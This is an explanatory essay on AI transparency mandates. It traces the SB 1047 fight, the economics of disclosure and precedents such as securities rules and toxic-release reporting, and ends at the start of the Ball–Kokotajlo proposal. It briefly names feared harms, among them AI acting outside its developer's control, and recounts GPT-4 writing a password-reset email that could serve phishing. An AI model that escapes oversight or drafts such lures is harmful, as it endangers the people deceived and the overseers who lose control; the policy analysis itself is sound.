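# Transparency mandates as common ground between libertarians and AI safety advocates

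## What was being argued about before October 2024

A transparency mandate is a law that requires a company to disclose information without specifying how it must build its product. In AI policy, such mandates apply mostly to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They usually require these companies to publish how they test for and limit the worst dangers, report serious incidents to the government, and leave employees free to raise alarms. California enacted requirements of this kind in September 2025 with SB 53.

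Some of the support for transparency mandates came from market-oriented analysts and AI safety advocates who had spent most of 2024 fighting over SB 1047. This Californian bill went well beyond disclosure and would have made developers of the largest models answerable for preventing catastrophes. Market-oriented analysts are policy writers who presume against regulation and prefer to rely on markets, courts and competition; some, but not all, are libertarians. Safety advocates are researchers and campaigners who think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and want to reduce that risk. The headline of Goldman (2024), *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, compared the dispute to the feud between the rival gangs in *West Side Story*. On a podcast days after California's governor vetoed the bill, the law professor Kevin Frazier said it had become "a litmus test" for membership of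 the AI safety community (Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues, 2024, *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill*). On the same podcast, Dean Ball of George Mason University's Mercatus Center, one of the bill's most persistent critics, praised its disclosure provisions and said he was writing a transparency proposal with a friend.

That is less odd than it looks. The two sides disagreed largely about facts, and a handful of companies held most of the facts.

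### Dangers that few people can inspect

SB 53 counts a company as a frontier developer if it trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it puts heavier duties on those with over $500 million in yearly revenue, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). SB 1047, the earlier bill, used the same computing threshold. The committee noted in its mid-2024 analysis of that bill that the most advanced models of the day had used roughly a tenth as much computing, so the 2024 debate was about models that no company had yet shown the public.

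Safety advocates feared roughly three kinds of harm from AI models. A model might help people who lack the expertise to make a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. It might carry out a cyberattack on critical infrastructure such as a power grid, or give precise instructions for one. Or it might act with little human supervision, perhaps outside its developer's control, and do things that would be serious crimes if a person did them. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group that later co-sponsored SB 1047 through its political arm, published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Estimates of the odds varied widely. Ball recalled that Dan Hendrycks, who runs the center, had put the probability of doom at 80 percent. The podcast's host, the law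 professor Alan Rozenshtein, put it at 5 percent and said that was still a big problem.

Outsiders have little evidence for judging between such numbers. A developer trains a model, tests it privately for dangerous abilities, and decides whether to sell it, and nobody else can examine it before release. After release, most users can put questions to the model but cannot look at its weights, the numbers that determine what it does. They also don't know which tests the company ran, how hard its staff tried to make the model misbehave, or what the company expects of its next model. Ball spoke of "a substantial information asymmetry" between himself and people at the laboratories, and gave the example of OpenAI's o1 models, released in September 2024, which improved their answers by working longer on each question. They appeared to fall below SB 1047's size threshold, yet they beat everything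 else on the market in standard tests, and Ball could not say how OpenAI had done it. The companies "both do the homework and grade the homework", as Peter Wildeford, co-founder of a policy institute, put it in Transformer's 2025 article *We need to know what's happening with AI*.

### From promises to licences

Governments can respond to a danger of this sort in several ways, which differ in how much a company must do and, less obviously, in how much the state must know.

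| Option | What a company has to do | What the state has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary promises | Keep its word, on terms it helped to write | Persuade companies to sign |
| Disclosure | Publish its safety practices and report incidents truthfully | Choose what to ask for; punish silence and falsehood |
| Liability | Take reasonable care, and pay if carelessness causes harm | Supply courts that can judge what care was reasonable |
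| Audits | Open its records to an outside examiner | Settle who may audit, and against what standard |
| Licensing | Hold a product back until a regulator approves it | Judge before release whether the product is safe enough |

Liability is hard to place in this order because much of it already exists. Kohler and Klaus (2024), in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, pointed out that ordinary tort law, under which people sue over injuries, obliges AI developers to take reasonable care whether or not a legislature mentions AI. Tort law does not require a regulator to act in advance, but courts apply it after the harm is done, and a verdict is a poor remedy for a mass-casualty attack.

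An auditor can easily check whether a company followed its own plan, but judging whether the plan was any good requires a standard, and critics of SB 1047 said that AI safety had none. Kohler and Klaus replied that such standards might develop through independent assessment. The bill came closest to licensing in a mid-2024 draft. Starting in 2028, that draft would have barred developers from releasing a large model without a certificate of compliance from an accredited auditor. The legislature dropped the certificate requirement before the final vote.

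Disclosure is the least demanding of these measures to carry legal force. It is also the only binding one the state can use before it, a court or an auditor has worked out what a safe model looks like. That appealed strongly to people who could not agree on how dangerous the technology was.

### What each side was afraid of

Ball's writing is a fair guide to the market-oriented case, which he made early and repeatedly. In April, Ball (2024), in *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)*, objected that the bill would make developers guarantee, under penalty of perjury, that a general-purpose tool had no hazardous capability. He asked whether Steve Jobs and Steve Wozniak would have founded Apple on such terms. The legislature had softened the bill and removed the perjury clause by the time he published his longest attack, *SB 1047 is Amended*, in his newsletter Hyperdimensional,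 but his main complaint remained. He wrote that public policy "should react to known facts" and objected that the legislature was proposing to enforce safety standards that did not exist. He argued that a duty of "reasonable care" meant little when nobody knew which tests would reveal a dangerous model.

A second worry was capture, in which a regulator ends up serving whoever presses it hardest. Ball predicted an inexpert agency under pressure from lawyers, teachers, doctors and other groups whose work AI threatened. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, feared instead that the rules would entrench the largest AI companies. However, Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, a blog post based on anonymous supporters of the bill, pointed out that OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it. Anthropic (2024) told the governor only that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its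 costs" and that it was not certain of this. The three companies' opposition is good evidence against a plot by the large companies, but weaker evidence about the effect of the rules, because a company can dislike a regulation that hurts its smaller rivals more.

Opponents also argued that the bill would reduce innovation, especially in open models, whose weights anyone may download and alter. Developers cannot monitor what others do with these models, so a duty to prevent misuse burdens open developers most. NetChoice, another trade group, said that nobody would develop open-source AI under the bill. Some opponents overstated the bill's requirements. Texas Public Policy Foundation's *The California Approach* said the bill demanded zero possibility of hazardous capabilities, but even the early drafts required only "reasonable assurance". But Rozenshtein, who was not hostile to safety concerns,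 also doubted that advanced open models could survive under the bill.

Safety advocates argued against waiting for evidence of harm. The Assembly committee's analysis quoted the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, as saying that regulation that waits for concrete harms will almost certainly come too late. A manufacturer can recall a faulty car, but nobody can recall model weights once they are released or bring back the victims of a pandemic. On this view, Ball's demand for known facts could not be met until the disaster had already happened.

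AI safety advocates also distrusted the people making decisions about AI. A 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems objected to leaving such choices to "unelected tech leaders". The concern applies even if those leaders mean well, because they compete with one another and profit from release, while the public that would bear the harm has no say.

Ball called SB 1047 fundamentally flawed, but in the same essay he made a concession that both sides might have made more of. He granted that if AI became so dangerous that releasing it untested would be wildly irresponsible, a law like the amended bill would be "among the lightest touch ways of mitigating foreseeable harms". He did not believe AI was that dangerous in 2024, and he promised to change his mind if evidence appeared. The main disagreement was therefore empirical, and a person could hold either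 view and still want to see what the laboratories had found.

### SB 1047 and its veto

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and crossed the 10^26 threshold. It would have required their developers to take reasonable care against "critical harms", meaning mass casualties, $500 million of damage from certain causes, or comparably grave harm. It would also have forbidden release where an unreasonable risk remained, required the ability to shut a model down, and let the state's attorney general sue. Companies renting out large computing clusters would have had to check their customers, and a new Board of Frontier Models would have overseen updates to the threshold. The dispute centered on these provisions, and *The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025) lists liability, shutdown, customer checks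 and the rigid computing threshold among the most controversial. The bill would also have required developers to publish their safety protocols, report safety incidents within 72 hours, and let employees warn the state of grave dangers even where the company had broken no law. These requirements were much less controversial. Ball called openness about safety plans "just a good idea in general" and thought that whistleblower protection, and possibly audits, could stand on their own. He had reservations about the details, though, and had warned in his essay that giving California unredacted plans might expose classified information about weapons.

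Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous, and that the bill did not consider whether a system was being used in a risky setting. He wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading. Readers on both sides found the message hard to follow because it faulted the bill for covering too little while also pleading for innovation. Astral Codex Ten wrote that this position had no constituency. Ball agreed that the message was full of contradictions, though he thought o1 supported Newsom's doubt about size thresholds. Newsom did not object to published protocols or protection for employees, which matters for the later agreement. He wrote that "safety protocols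 must be adopted", and on the same day he announced that outside experts would help the state prepare a better approach.

### Promises without legal force

Until the state found that approach, the public had to rely on companies' promises. In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to a set of commitments at the White House. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), they promised to test their systems for security, guard their model weights and publish reports on what their systems could and could not do. Another framework followed at an international summit in Seoul in 2024. Several developers also published safety frameworks, which describe levels of risk a model might reach and the precautions the company plans for each. Supporters of SB 1047 could therefore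 argue, with some justification, that the bill mostly required companies to do what they had already promised.

The promises were plainly weak from the first day. Associated Press' *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023) noted that some of them called for outside oversight without specifying who would audit the technology or hold anyone to account. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, made a similar criticism after the veto. In his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, he said that voluntary commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public". Events in 2025 gave him some support. Transformer reported that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published any safety results, and that OpenAI issued no safety report for GPT-4.1. Some people defended Google on the ground that the White House text set no date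 for such reports. Perhaps it didn't, but a commitment that lets the company choose the date is of little use to someone who needs the warning before release.

Ball saw merit in letting frontier companies govern themselves, because they could experiment and legislatures could later write what had worked into law. But legislatures can learn only from results they can see, and companies choose what to include in a voluntary report. Ball also had a political reason for unease, since the veto had not ended the demand for regulation. Newsom boasted of signing more than a dozen other AI bills in the previous 30 days, and some disappointed supporters of SB 1047 were talking of an alliance with trade unions and campaigners against disinformation to seek something far broader, a prospect Ball dreaded. In an essay that Astral Codex Ten quoted at length, he urged the two camps to consider SB 1047's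 components, audits, whistleblower protection and transparency, one at a time, and he bet that an honest effort on any of them would produce "something sensible". His own attempt, written with the safety advocate Daniel Kokotajlo, appeared that October.

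## When firms reveal risks unforced, and when disclosure laws work

Economists debated compulsory disclosure for decades before anyone proposed it for AI. Their work gives market-oriented analysts a reason to think such laws unnecessary, because a firm with a good product will usually want to prove that it is good. It also gives them a reason to prefer disclosure to heavier rules, because officials rarely know enough to tell a firm how to make its product. Both arguments depend on assumptions, several of which don't hold for frontier AI.

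### Hidden quality and the pressure to reveal it

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, described the basic problem using the example of used cars. Owners know whether their cars are good but buyers do not, so all cars sell at the same price, which reflects average quality. Owners of good cars decline to sell at that price. As they leave, the average quality falls, the price falls with it, and the owners of the next-best cars leave too. In his numerical example, quality ranges evenly from 0 to 2. Owners value a car at its quality and buyers value it at one and a half times its quality, so every car ought to change hands. But at any price p up to 2, owners offer only cars of quality below p, which average p/2. Buyers value those cars at only 3p/4 on average, which is less than the price, so nobody trades.

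Sellers in such a market also have little reason to improve their goods, because better quality from one seller raises the average for the whole group, which gets most of the return. Akerlof listed several institutions that counteract the problem, including guarantees, brand names and the licensing of doctors and barbers.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) shows that sellers will reveal quality without a regulator if buyers can check their statements afterwards. Suppose a seller has a closed box that can hold up to 100 apples. If the label is blank, a sensible buyer assumes the box is empty, since a seller with three apples could have written "at least three". If the label promises at least six, the buyer assumes exactly six for the same reason. The seller therefore does best by stating the true number. Economists call this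 unraveling, because sellers with the fullest boxes have reason to disclose first, then those with the next fullest, until only sellers with empty boxes stay silent.

Suppose five AI developers, A to E, sell models that differ only in safety. If customers knew how safe each model was, they would pay $100 a month for A's, $80 for B's, $60 for C's, $40 for D's and $20 for E's. They don't know, so they pay every developer the average, $60.

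| Developers still silent | What customers pay a silent developer | Who discloses next |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E | $60 | A, and earns $100 |
| B, C, D, E | $50 | B, and earns $80 |
| C, D, E | $40 | C, and earns $60 |
| D, E | $30 | D, and earns $40 |
| E | $20 | Nobody; customers have already worked out what E is |

A developer whose safety is worth q gains by revealing it whenever q is greater than m, the average value of safety among developers who stay silent. Unless all the silent developers are equally unsafe, at least one is above that average and gains by revealing its safety, so they cannot all stay silent.

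Grossman showed that even a monopolist who will never see the customer again ends up telling the truth, which matters for an industry with few sellers. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached a similar result for a salesman who may conceal facts about his product but may not misstate them. The buyer assumes that anything left out is unfavorable, so the salesman does best to leave out nothing. Grossman concluded that if disclosure and warranties cost nothing, "there is no role for government intervention to encourage disclosure". But he assumed that sellers cannot lie, and he distinguished laws that compel disclosure from laws against fraud, so even the pure market case includes a penalty for false statements.

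Unraveling is often incomplete in practice. In *Incomplete Disclosure*, Bederson and colleagues studied restaurants that could choose whether to display their hygiene grades. Some of the best A-grade restaurants did not display theirs, while weaker A's and stronger B's did. Customers who assumed that a restaurant was hiding a bad grade would therefore have misjudged some very clean ones. Bederson and colleagues thought the best explanation was that a restaurant with an excellent reputation can show confidence by not trying to prove itself.

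### Where frontier AI breaks the argument

Customers cannot check a claim that a model will not help someone build a weapon as easily as they can count apples. If nobody can check, all five developers will say that their models are as safe as A's, customers will ignore these claims, and the price will stay at $60, as in the used-car market. If A then cuts its safety to E's level and customers learn only the industry's average, the price falls from $60 to $44. A loses $16 a month per customer, although its product is now worth $80 less, and the other four developers lose $16 per customer too. A will therefore cut its safety if doing so saves it more than $16 a month per customer.

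Grossman argued that when a product's quality is hard to verify, its seller can offer a full warranty, and buyers will suspect a seller who offers less. This works for a car because breakdowns are easy to observe and the manufacturer can afford the repair. An AI developer could promise to compensate the victims of an epidemic that its model helped to cause, but bankruptcy would limit the payments to far less than the harm. Before awarding anything, a court would also have to decide how much the model had contributed.

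Disclosure is also expensive, since good tests take skilled staff and computing time. A detailed report may help rivals or show an attacker what a model can do. Suppose proving a model's safety costs its developer $25 a month per customer. A still gains by disclosing, because the $75 it keeps is more than it could get by staying silent. B keeps $55, which is more than the $50 average of the silent group it would otherwise join. C would keep only $35 but could get $40 by staying silent with D and E. Unraveling stops there, and customers pay the same price for three models that differ considerably in safety. Grossman acknowledged that his theorem fails when disclosure is costly, and told readers to treat his policy conclusion "with extreme caution".

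This doesn't by itself justify a law forcing the last three firms to disclose their risks. Disclosure would cost each of them $25 per customer, and if nothing else changed, C's customers would pay more and E's would pay less. The money is well spent only if customers leave E or E makes its model safer, and whether either happens is an empirical question.

Outsiders may not know what there is to disclose. A buyer can ask a diamond's weight and, if the seller won't answer, infer that the diamond is small. But Grossman conceded in a footnote that disclosure laws seem useful where a buyer "literally has no idea of what to ask", as with the countless possible defects of a house. Milgrom acknowledged that his model assumes the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". Nobody outside a frontier developer can verify that, as Ball's puzzlement over o1 illustrated.

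Suppose instead that there are ten developers, two at each of the five levels, and that only one of each pair has tested its model. Customers cannot distinguish a developer with no results from one that is hiding them. The tested developers worth $100, $80 and $60 publish their results. Those worth $40 and $20 stay silent, as do the five untested developers, which have nothing to report. The seven silent developers are worth about $51 on average, so the two with bad results gain by hiding them.

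Compulsory publication can discourage testing. While silence is legal, a developer can test its model, publish a good result and bury a bad one. Before it knows the result, it can expect to earn about $69, less the cost of the test, against $51 for a developer that never tests. If the law makes every tester publish, customers know that a silent developer is merely untested. A developer can then expect $60 whether or not it tests, so it has no commercial reason to pay for the test. Polinsky and Shavell made this argument in general form in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2006). Disclosure laws work better for information that firms already have than for information they would have to seek out. A sensible AI law would therefore require developers to disclose whether and how they tested, as well as what they found.

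The last assumption matters most for catastrophic risk. In all these examples, customers pay for safety because they are the ones in danger. If a model helps a terrorist cause an epidemic, most of the victims will never have bought a subscription. Suppose that nine tenths of the benefit of a safer model goes to strangers, and customers pay only for the tenth that protects them. The five models are now worth $10, $8, $6, $4 and $2 to customers. If disclosure is free and verifiable, unraveling works perfectly and every developer tells the truth. A then earns $8 a month more than E for a model worth $80 more to the world. If the extra safety costs A $30, A loses money by providing it.

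Honest disclosure informs customers about a danger but gives them no reason to pay for other people's protection, and better reporting cannot change that. Market-oriented analysts can fairly reply that a disaster would also ruin the company responsible, and that large corporate customers fear being connected with one. But the company cannot lose more than it owns, even if the harm to others is greater. Disclosure of a danger to third parties therefore has to reach someone who can penalize the company for causing it, such as a court, a legislature, an insurer, an investor who fears all of them, or a neighbor who can take the story to a newspaper.

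### What officials can know

Even when a market hides information, officials may not be able to use it well. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) argued that the knowledge an economy runs on never exists in one place. Much of it concerns particular circumstances, such as a half-empty ship or an idle machine. A central board would have to receive such facts as statistics, which lump together things that differ in ways that may matter to the decision. Prices convey this knowledge better. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and thousands of people use less of it, though hardly any of them know what happened. Hayek concluded that decisions should rest with the "man on the spot", who knows the circumstances and sees the prices.

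Much of the opposition to AI licensing rests on this reasoning. The engineers who trained a model know which safeguards work and which only slow the product down, while an agency would learn this late and only in summary. Ball made a related complaint in 2024, that nobody knew which tests would reveal a dangerous model, though this applies to developers as well as regulators.

Hayek allowed an exception that fits frontier AI fairly well. He wrote that a body of well-chosen experts may have the best command of scientific knowledge, although somebody still has to choose the experts. Whether a model can help a novice grow a pathogen is close to a scientific question, and a good laboratory could investigate it. The relevant knowledge is also concentrated, mostly in a few companies. Market prices don't reflect a danger that nobody pays for.

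Disclosure fits Hayek's view of knowledge better than either licensing or no regulation, because the company shares information but still makes the decision. Hayek said that the man on the spot needed information from the larger system as well as local knowledge. Where prices cannot supply that information, published test results might. But his objection to statistics applies to disclosure too. If the state makes every developer fill in the same form, the answers may omit whatever was unusual and dangerous about a particular model.

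### What securities disclosure did for investors

Since the 1930s, American companies selling shares to the public have had to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and disclose their finances. Stigler, a Chicago economist, asked in *Public Regulation of the Securities Markets* (1964) whether this had made investors better off. He compared large new issues of industrial shares from 1923 to 1928, before the SEC existed, with issues from 1949 to 1955, following their prices for five years and adjusting for movements in the market. Relative to the market, common shares in the early group stood at 81.9 percent of their offer price after one year and those in the later group at 81.6 percent, so buyers in both periods had lost about a fifth of their money.

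The regulated issues did look better after three years, at 72.6 percent against 56.2. Stigler attributed this mainly to the many companies that had issued shares in 1928, just before the Depression. He also guessed that registration could cost as much as 5 percent of the value of an issue, and doubted that the SEC had "saved the purchasers of new issues one dollar".

Stigler's test was less decisive than that sentence suggests. Investors who know that they know little will pay less, so average returns can be the same with and without disclosure. Better information should make returns less scattered, and the standard deviation of the one-year results did fall, from 43.7 to 23.9. Stigler found this puzzling, and thought the disappearance of most young companies from the market was a more likely explanation than better information. Firms less than three years old made 38 of the 53 common share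 issues from 1923 to 1927, but only 6 of 26 from 1949 to 1954. If the paperwork kept them out, disclosure had a drawback that opponents of AI regulation would recognize.

Stigler was also attacking an official study, led by the lawyer Milton Cohen, that recommended the SEC do more. Howell Jackson, writing in ProMarket in 2024, judged that Cohen had proved right about extending oversight to shares traded "over the counter", outside the main exchanges, and that Stigler had proved right to demand evidence. Joel Seligman, also in ProMarket, argued that the critics had underestimated the historical record of fraud.

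Congress extended the disclosure rules to large over-the-counter companies in 1964, which gave economists a much better experiment. *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments* (2006), by Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen, compared these companies with ones already listed on the main exchanges, which had been under similar rules since 1934. Between when the law was proposed and when it took effect, the shares of the most affected companies returned 11.5 to 22.1 percent more than those of the comparison group, after the usual adjustments for risk. The affected companies' shares gained about another 3.5 percent in the weeks around the announcement that they had begun to comply.

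This is good evidence that investors valued the rules, and it is hard to reconcile with the view that firms had already disclosed everything worth knowing. Some of the gain may have been money that insiders could no longer take for themselves as easily, which the study could not measure. Shareholders were also unusually well placed to use what they learned, because they bore the losses themselves, had professional analysts to read the accounts for them, and could sell their shares.

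### When people ignore disclosures

Most disclosure laws are aimed at readers with much less skill and patience. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) found several hundred such statutes in California, Michigan and Illinois alone, on subjects from mortgages to dog breeders. The two law professors reviewed research on the laws' effects and concluded that they regularly fail. Ben-Shahar (2014) was blunter in *More Than You Wanted to Know*, writing that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

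Their explanation begins with why legislators favor disclosure. It appeals both to people who like free markets and to people who want to protect individual choice. It costs the treasury almost nothing, and companies accept it for fear of something worse. The Truth in Lending Act of 1968 passed the Senate by 92 votes to none. When a disclosure law fails, legislators conclude that it asked for too little and require more, which leaves readers with more information than they can absorb. Minnesota once issued a 16-page report comparing 38 health plans on 20 measures, and consumers found it cumbersome. Ben-Shahar and Schneider add that each new form competes for attention with every other form, a problem that legislators considering one law at a time never see.

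Vague laws make the problem worse. Grossman noted that a company which must reveal every "material" fact will overwhelm its readers with documents, since a disappointed buyer may later sue over anything it left out. A strict limit on length doesn't solve this. Milgrom showed that when a buyer can take in only a few facts, the seller will pick the most favorable ones. The buyer can allow for this but still learns less.

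This criticism may apply only partly to AI. The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* objected that Ben-Shahar and Schneider had overreached and ignored many mandates that seem to work. The two professors mainly criticized standard forms that the law requires experts to give novices facing unfamiliar choices. A frontier developer's safety report is read largely by researchers, journalists, rivals and officials, some of whom will read even the appendices. The professors' doubts about what to measure are harder to dismiss. Hospitals have published "report cards" for years, but scholars have struggled to find reliable measures of medical quality, partly because the best doctors attract the riskiest patients. AI developers could be judged unfairly in a similar way, because the developer that looks hardest for dangerous abilities will probably find the most.

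Defenders of disclosure long cited Los Angeles restaurants as their favorite counterexample. In 1998 the county began giving restaurants hygiene grades to display in their windows. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that inspection scores rose by about 5 percent and that customers began to respond to differences in hygiene. They also compared Los Angeles with the rest of California from 1995 to 1999 and found that grading cut hospitalizations for foodborne illness by 20 percent.

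*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) expanded the hospital data and added records of illnesses that doctors must report, and the health result no longer held. Southern California had a huge salmonella outbreak in the years before the grades appeared. Illness then fell sharply across the region in 1998, including in counties that had not changed their grading. When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to those counties, they found the same apparent benefit. In their reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended the decline relative to the state as a whole, but conceded that it was not statistically significant relative to the rest of Southern California.

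The reanalysis does not prove that the grades were useless. A few outbreaks cause most hospitalizations, and Ho and colleagues acknowledged that better study designs would miss even a substantial effect. The higher inspection scores are also encouraging, although inspectors may have become more generous once a bad grade could drive customers away. If food poisoning in a county of more than nine million people is too irregular to show whether the grades worked, nobody will be able to show from the number of AI catastrophes whether a disclosure law prevented any, so researchers will have to look at what developers do.

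In San Francisco, the way restaurant hygiene scores were presented made a difference. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study conducted with the city and the review site Yelp, found that posting the scores online cut purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants by 12 percent relative to others. A prominent warning on the worst restaurants cut purchase intentions by a further 9 percent, and restaurants that received a warning became less likely to receive a second.

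### Factories and their neighbors

A hygiene grade informs the diner who might fall ill, but factory pollution harms people who may never buy the factory's products, which makes it a closer match for catastrophic AI risk. After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, Congress passed a law requiring American factories to report their yearly releases of listed toxic chemicals. The law did not limit the releases. The government has published the figures for each plant in the Toxics Release Inventory since 1989.

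Hamilton's *Pollution as News* (1995) found that companies in the Toxics Release Inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day the first figures came out. Konar and Cohen's *Information as Regulation* (1997) found that the companies whose shares fell most later cut their emissions more than others in their industries. Monsanto acted before the figures were published. In 1988 its chief executive promised to reduce the company's toxic air emissions by 90 percent within a few years. Reported releases fell by nearly half between 1988 and 1999 across the industries and chemicals that the inventory had covered from the start.

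Disclosure cannot be credited with all of that decline, because Congress also tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990. Some of the decline may not have been real, either. Factories estimate their own releases, and de Marchi and Hamilton, in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (2006), compared the reports with readings from government air monitors. The monitors did not always show the large declines that factories reported, and the reported figures for lead and nitric acid looked particularly doubtful.

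The Toxics Release Inventory is the best precedent for disclosure that protects third parties, but AI may lack the conditions that made it work. A pound of benzene means the same thing at any factory, so a newspaper could rank the local polluters and a manager could see what would improve the ranking. Investors could guess that a high figure meant future lawsuits or stricter regulation, which gave them a financial reason to care about harm to other people's health. AI safety has no such unit. Two developers may both report a "moderate" risk and mean different things, and a company can make its report look better without making its model safer. Restaurant grades and company accounts had some protection against this because public inspectors assigned the grades and professional auditors checked the accounts.

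### Reporting mistakes in confidence

Publicity can also discourage people from admitting mistakes, and aviation dealt with this by keeping the reporter's name secret. On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood an ambiguous instruction about when it was safe to descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. They told United, which warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

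The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by inviting reports of such near misses, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend them. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports. Its staff remove identifying details and send out warnings about hazards. The FAA waives penalties for most unintentional violations if the person reports within ten days, but accidents and crimes do not qualify. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others have since filed about two million reports.

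Flying has become far safer since 1976, but so many things changed at once that nobody can say how much these reports contributed. Filing is also voluntary, so the reports can't be used to measure how common a hazard is. But they show that a reporting system can obtain confessions that a regulator could not, and that every other company can learn from one company's near miss. The system works without customers having to read anything, so most of Ben-Shahar and Schneider's objections don't apply to it.

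Unlike a pilot, who will be aboard if the next approach goes wrong, an AI developer may profit from a release whose dangers fall mainly on others. Confidential reporting can teach a company about risks it already wants to avoid, but it puts no pressure on a company that would rather take them, because customers, investors and voters never learn the company's name. A government that wants candor and pressure may therefore need both private reports of mistakes and public statements that somebody can check.

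## October 2024: a joint proposal by two opponents

Sixteen days after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Dean Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo proposed that frontier developers make public statements about their models and let employees warn the government in private. Ball had opposed the bill and Kokotajlo had campaigned for it. In TIME's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), they wrote that they still disagreed about the bill's merits but had found, in private conversation, "wide areas of agreement" about the state of AI.

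### How they came to write together

Ball had attacked SB 1047 in the week it appeared. In Hyperdimensional's *California's Effort to Strangle AI*, he objected that the first draft called for developers to rule out hazardous capabilities before training a model. To show how hard that would be, he gave GPT-4 a request in broken English, supposedly from the IT director of a wastewater plant, for an email telling all employees to reset their passwords. GPT-4 wrote the email, which a hacker could have used to steal the passwords, and nothing in the request revealed that purpose. After the veto, he told Rozenshtein and colleagues that he wanted more transparency, provided it did not expropriate the companies' intellectual property or harm national security.

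Kokotajlo spent about two years at OpenAI, mostly forecasting AI progress and planning for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that matches the best humans at every cognitive task. He left in April 2024 because he no longer believed the company would handle AGI responsibly. He refused to sign an exit agreement that would have barred him from criticizing OpenAI, even though refusing put shares worth millions of dollars at risk. After a public outcry, OpenAI changed its policy, and he kept the shares.

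That August he and another former employee, William Saunders, urged Newsom and the legislature's leaders to pass SB 1047. Their *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024) said that the public needed "accurate information, not just voluntary disclosures from companies". As one reason for distrust, they said that GPT-4 had been released in India in violation of OpenAI's own safety procedures. They also praised the bill for letting companies redact sensitive information and for protecting only disclosures made to government officials. Kokotajlo had therefore accepted Ball's main conditions before the two men wrote anything together.

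Ball's views had also changed. Shortly before the November election, he and Kokotajlo discussed the article with Nathan Labenz on the Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections*. Ball said that an essay Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 had so accurately predicted what following AI in 2024 would be like that he could no longer easily discount Kokotajlo's warnings of catastrophe. Since August, Ball had also become confident enough in rapid AI progress to think that public policy should account for it.

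### From uncertainty to disclosure

Ball and Kokotajlo's argument in TIME starts from uncertainty about AI's future. Some forecasters thought AI would matter about as much over the next decade as word processing had, others compared it to smartphones or the internet, and others expected something like a new species, smarter than humans. Developers train neural networks rather than program them, so surprises were likely. OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Meta had the best evidence, but by then they rarely published their most advanced research. All the frontier companies had said that AI policy should be set democratically. Ball and Kokotajlo replied that people cannot deliberate about something when they have no idea what it is. The result might be "clueless laws" that do harm, or inaction when the danger called for action.

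Ball had spent the year warning about bad laws and Kokotajlo about inaction, but people with such different fears can value the same information. Suppose that a strict AI law causes a loss of 30 if it proves unnecessary, that not having one causes a loss of 100 if it proves necessary, and that the right decision causes no loss. A skeptic who sees a 10 percent chance that the law is necessary will oppose it, since the expected loss is 10 without the law and 27 with it. Someone who puts the chance at 70 percent will support it, since the expected loss is 9 with the law and 70 without. Evidence that settled the question before the vote would be worth almost the same to both, 10 to the skeptic and 9 to the supporter, as long as somebody could act on it.

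The last step in the argument applies even without a catastrophe. Ball and Kokotajlo feared that companies could build world-changing systems more or less in secret, and that only the companies and perhaps top federal officials would know. They called such an imbalance of power "fundamentally inconsistent with our republican form of government".

The two men were closest on this point. Ball told The Cognitive Revolution that he had begun writing about AI because he feared centralized control. He imagined the CIA, a trading firm and a drug company having superintelligence while everyone else cleaned bathrooms. Kokotajlo thought that if developers learned to make AI reliably obedient, its owners would control it more completely than any dictator has controlled an army. He had also warmed to open models, which he used to oppose. Their worry about secrecy was reasonable. Hashim's *The best AI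 bill yet may not get far* quotes the policy analyst Dave Kasten, who pointed out in 2026 that Anthropic had released its Mythos model internally about a month before the US government knew of it.

### The four measures

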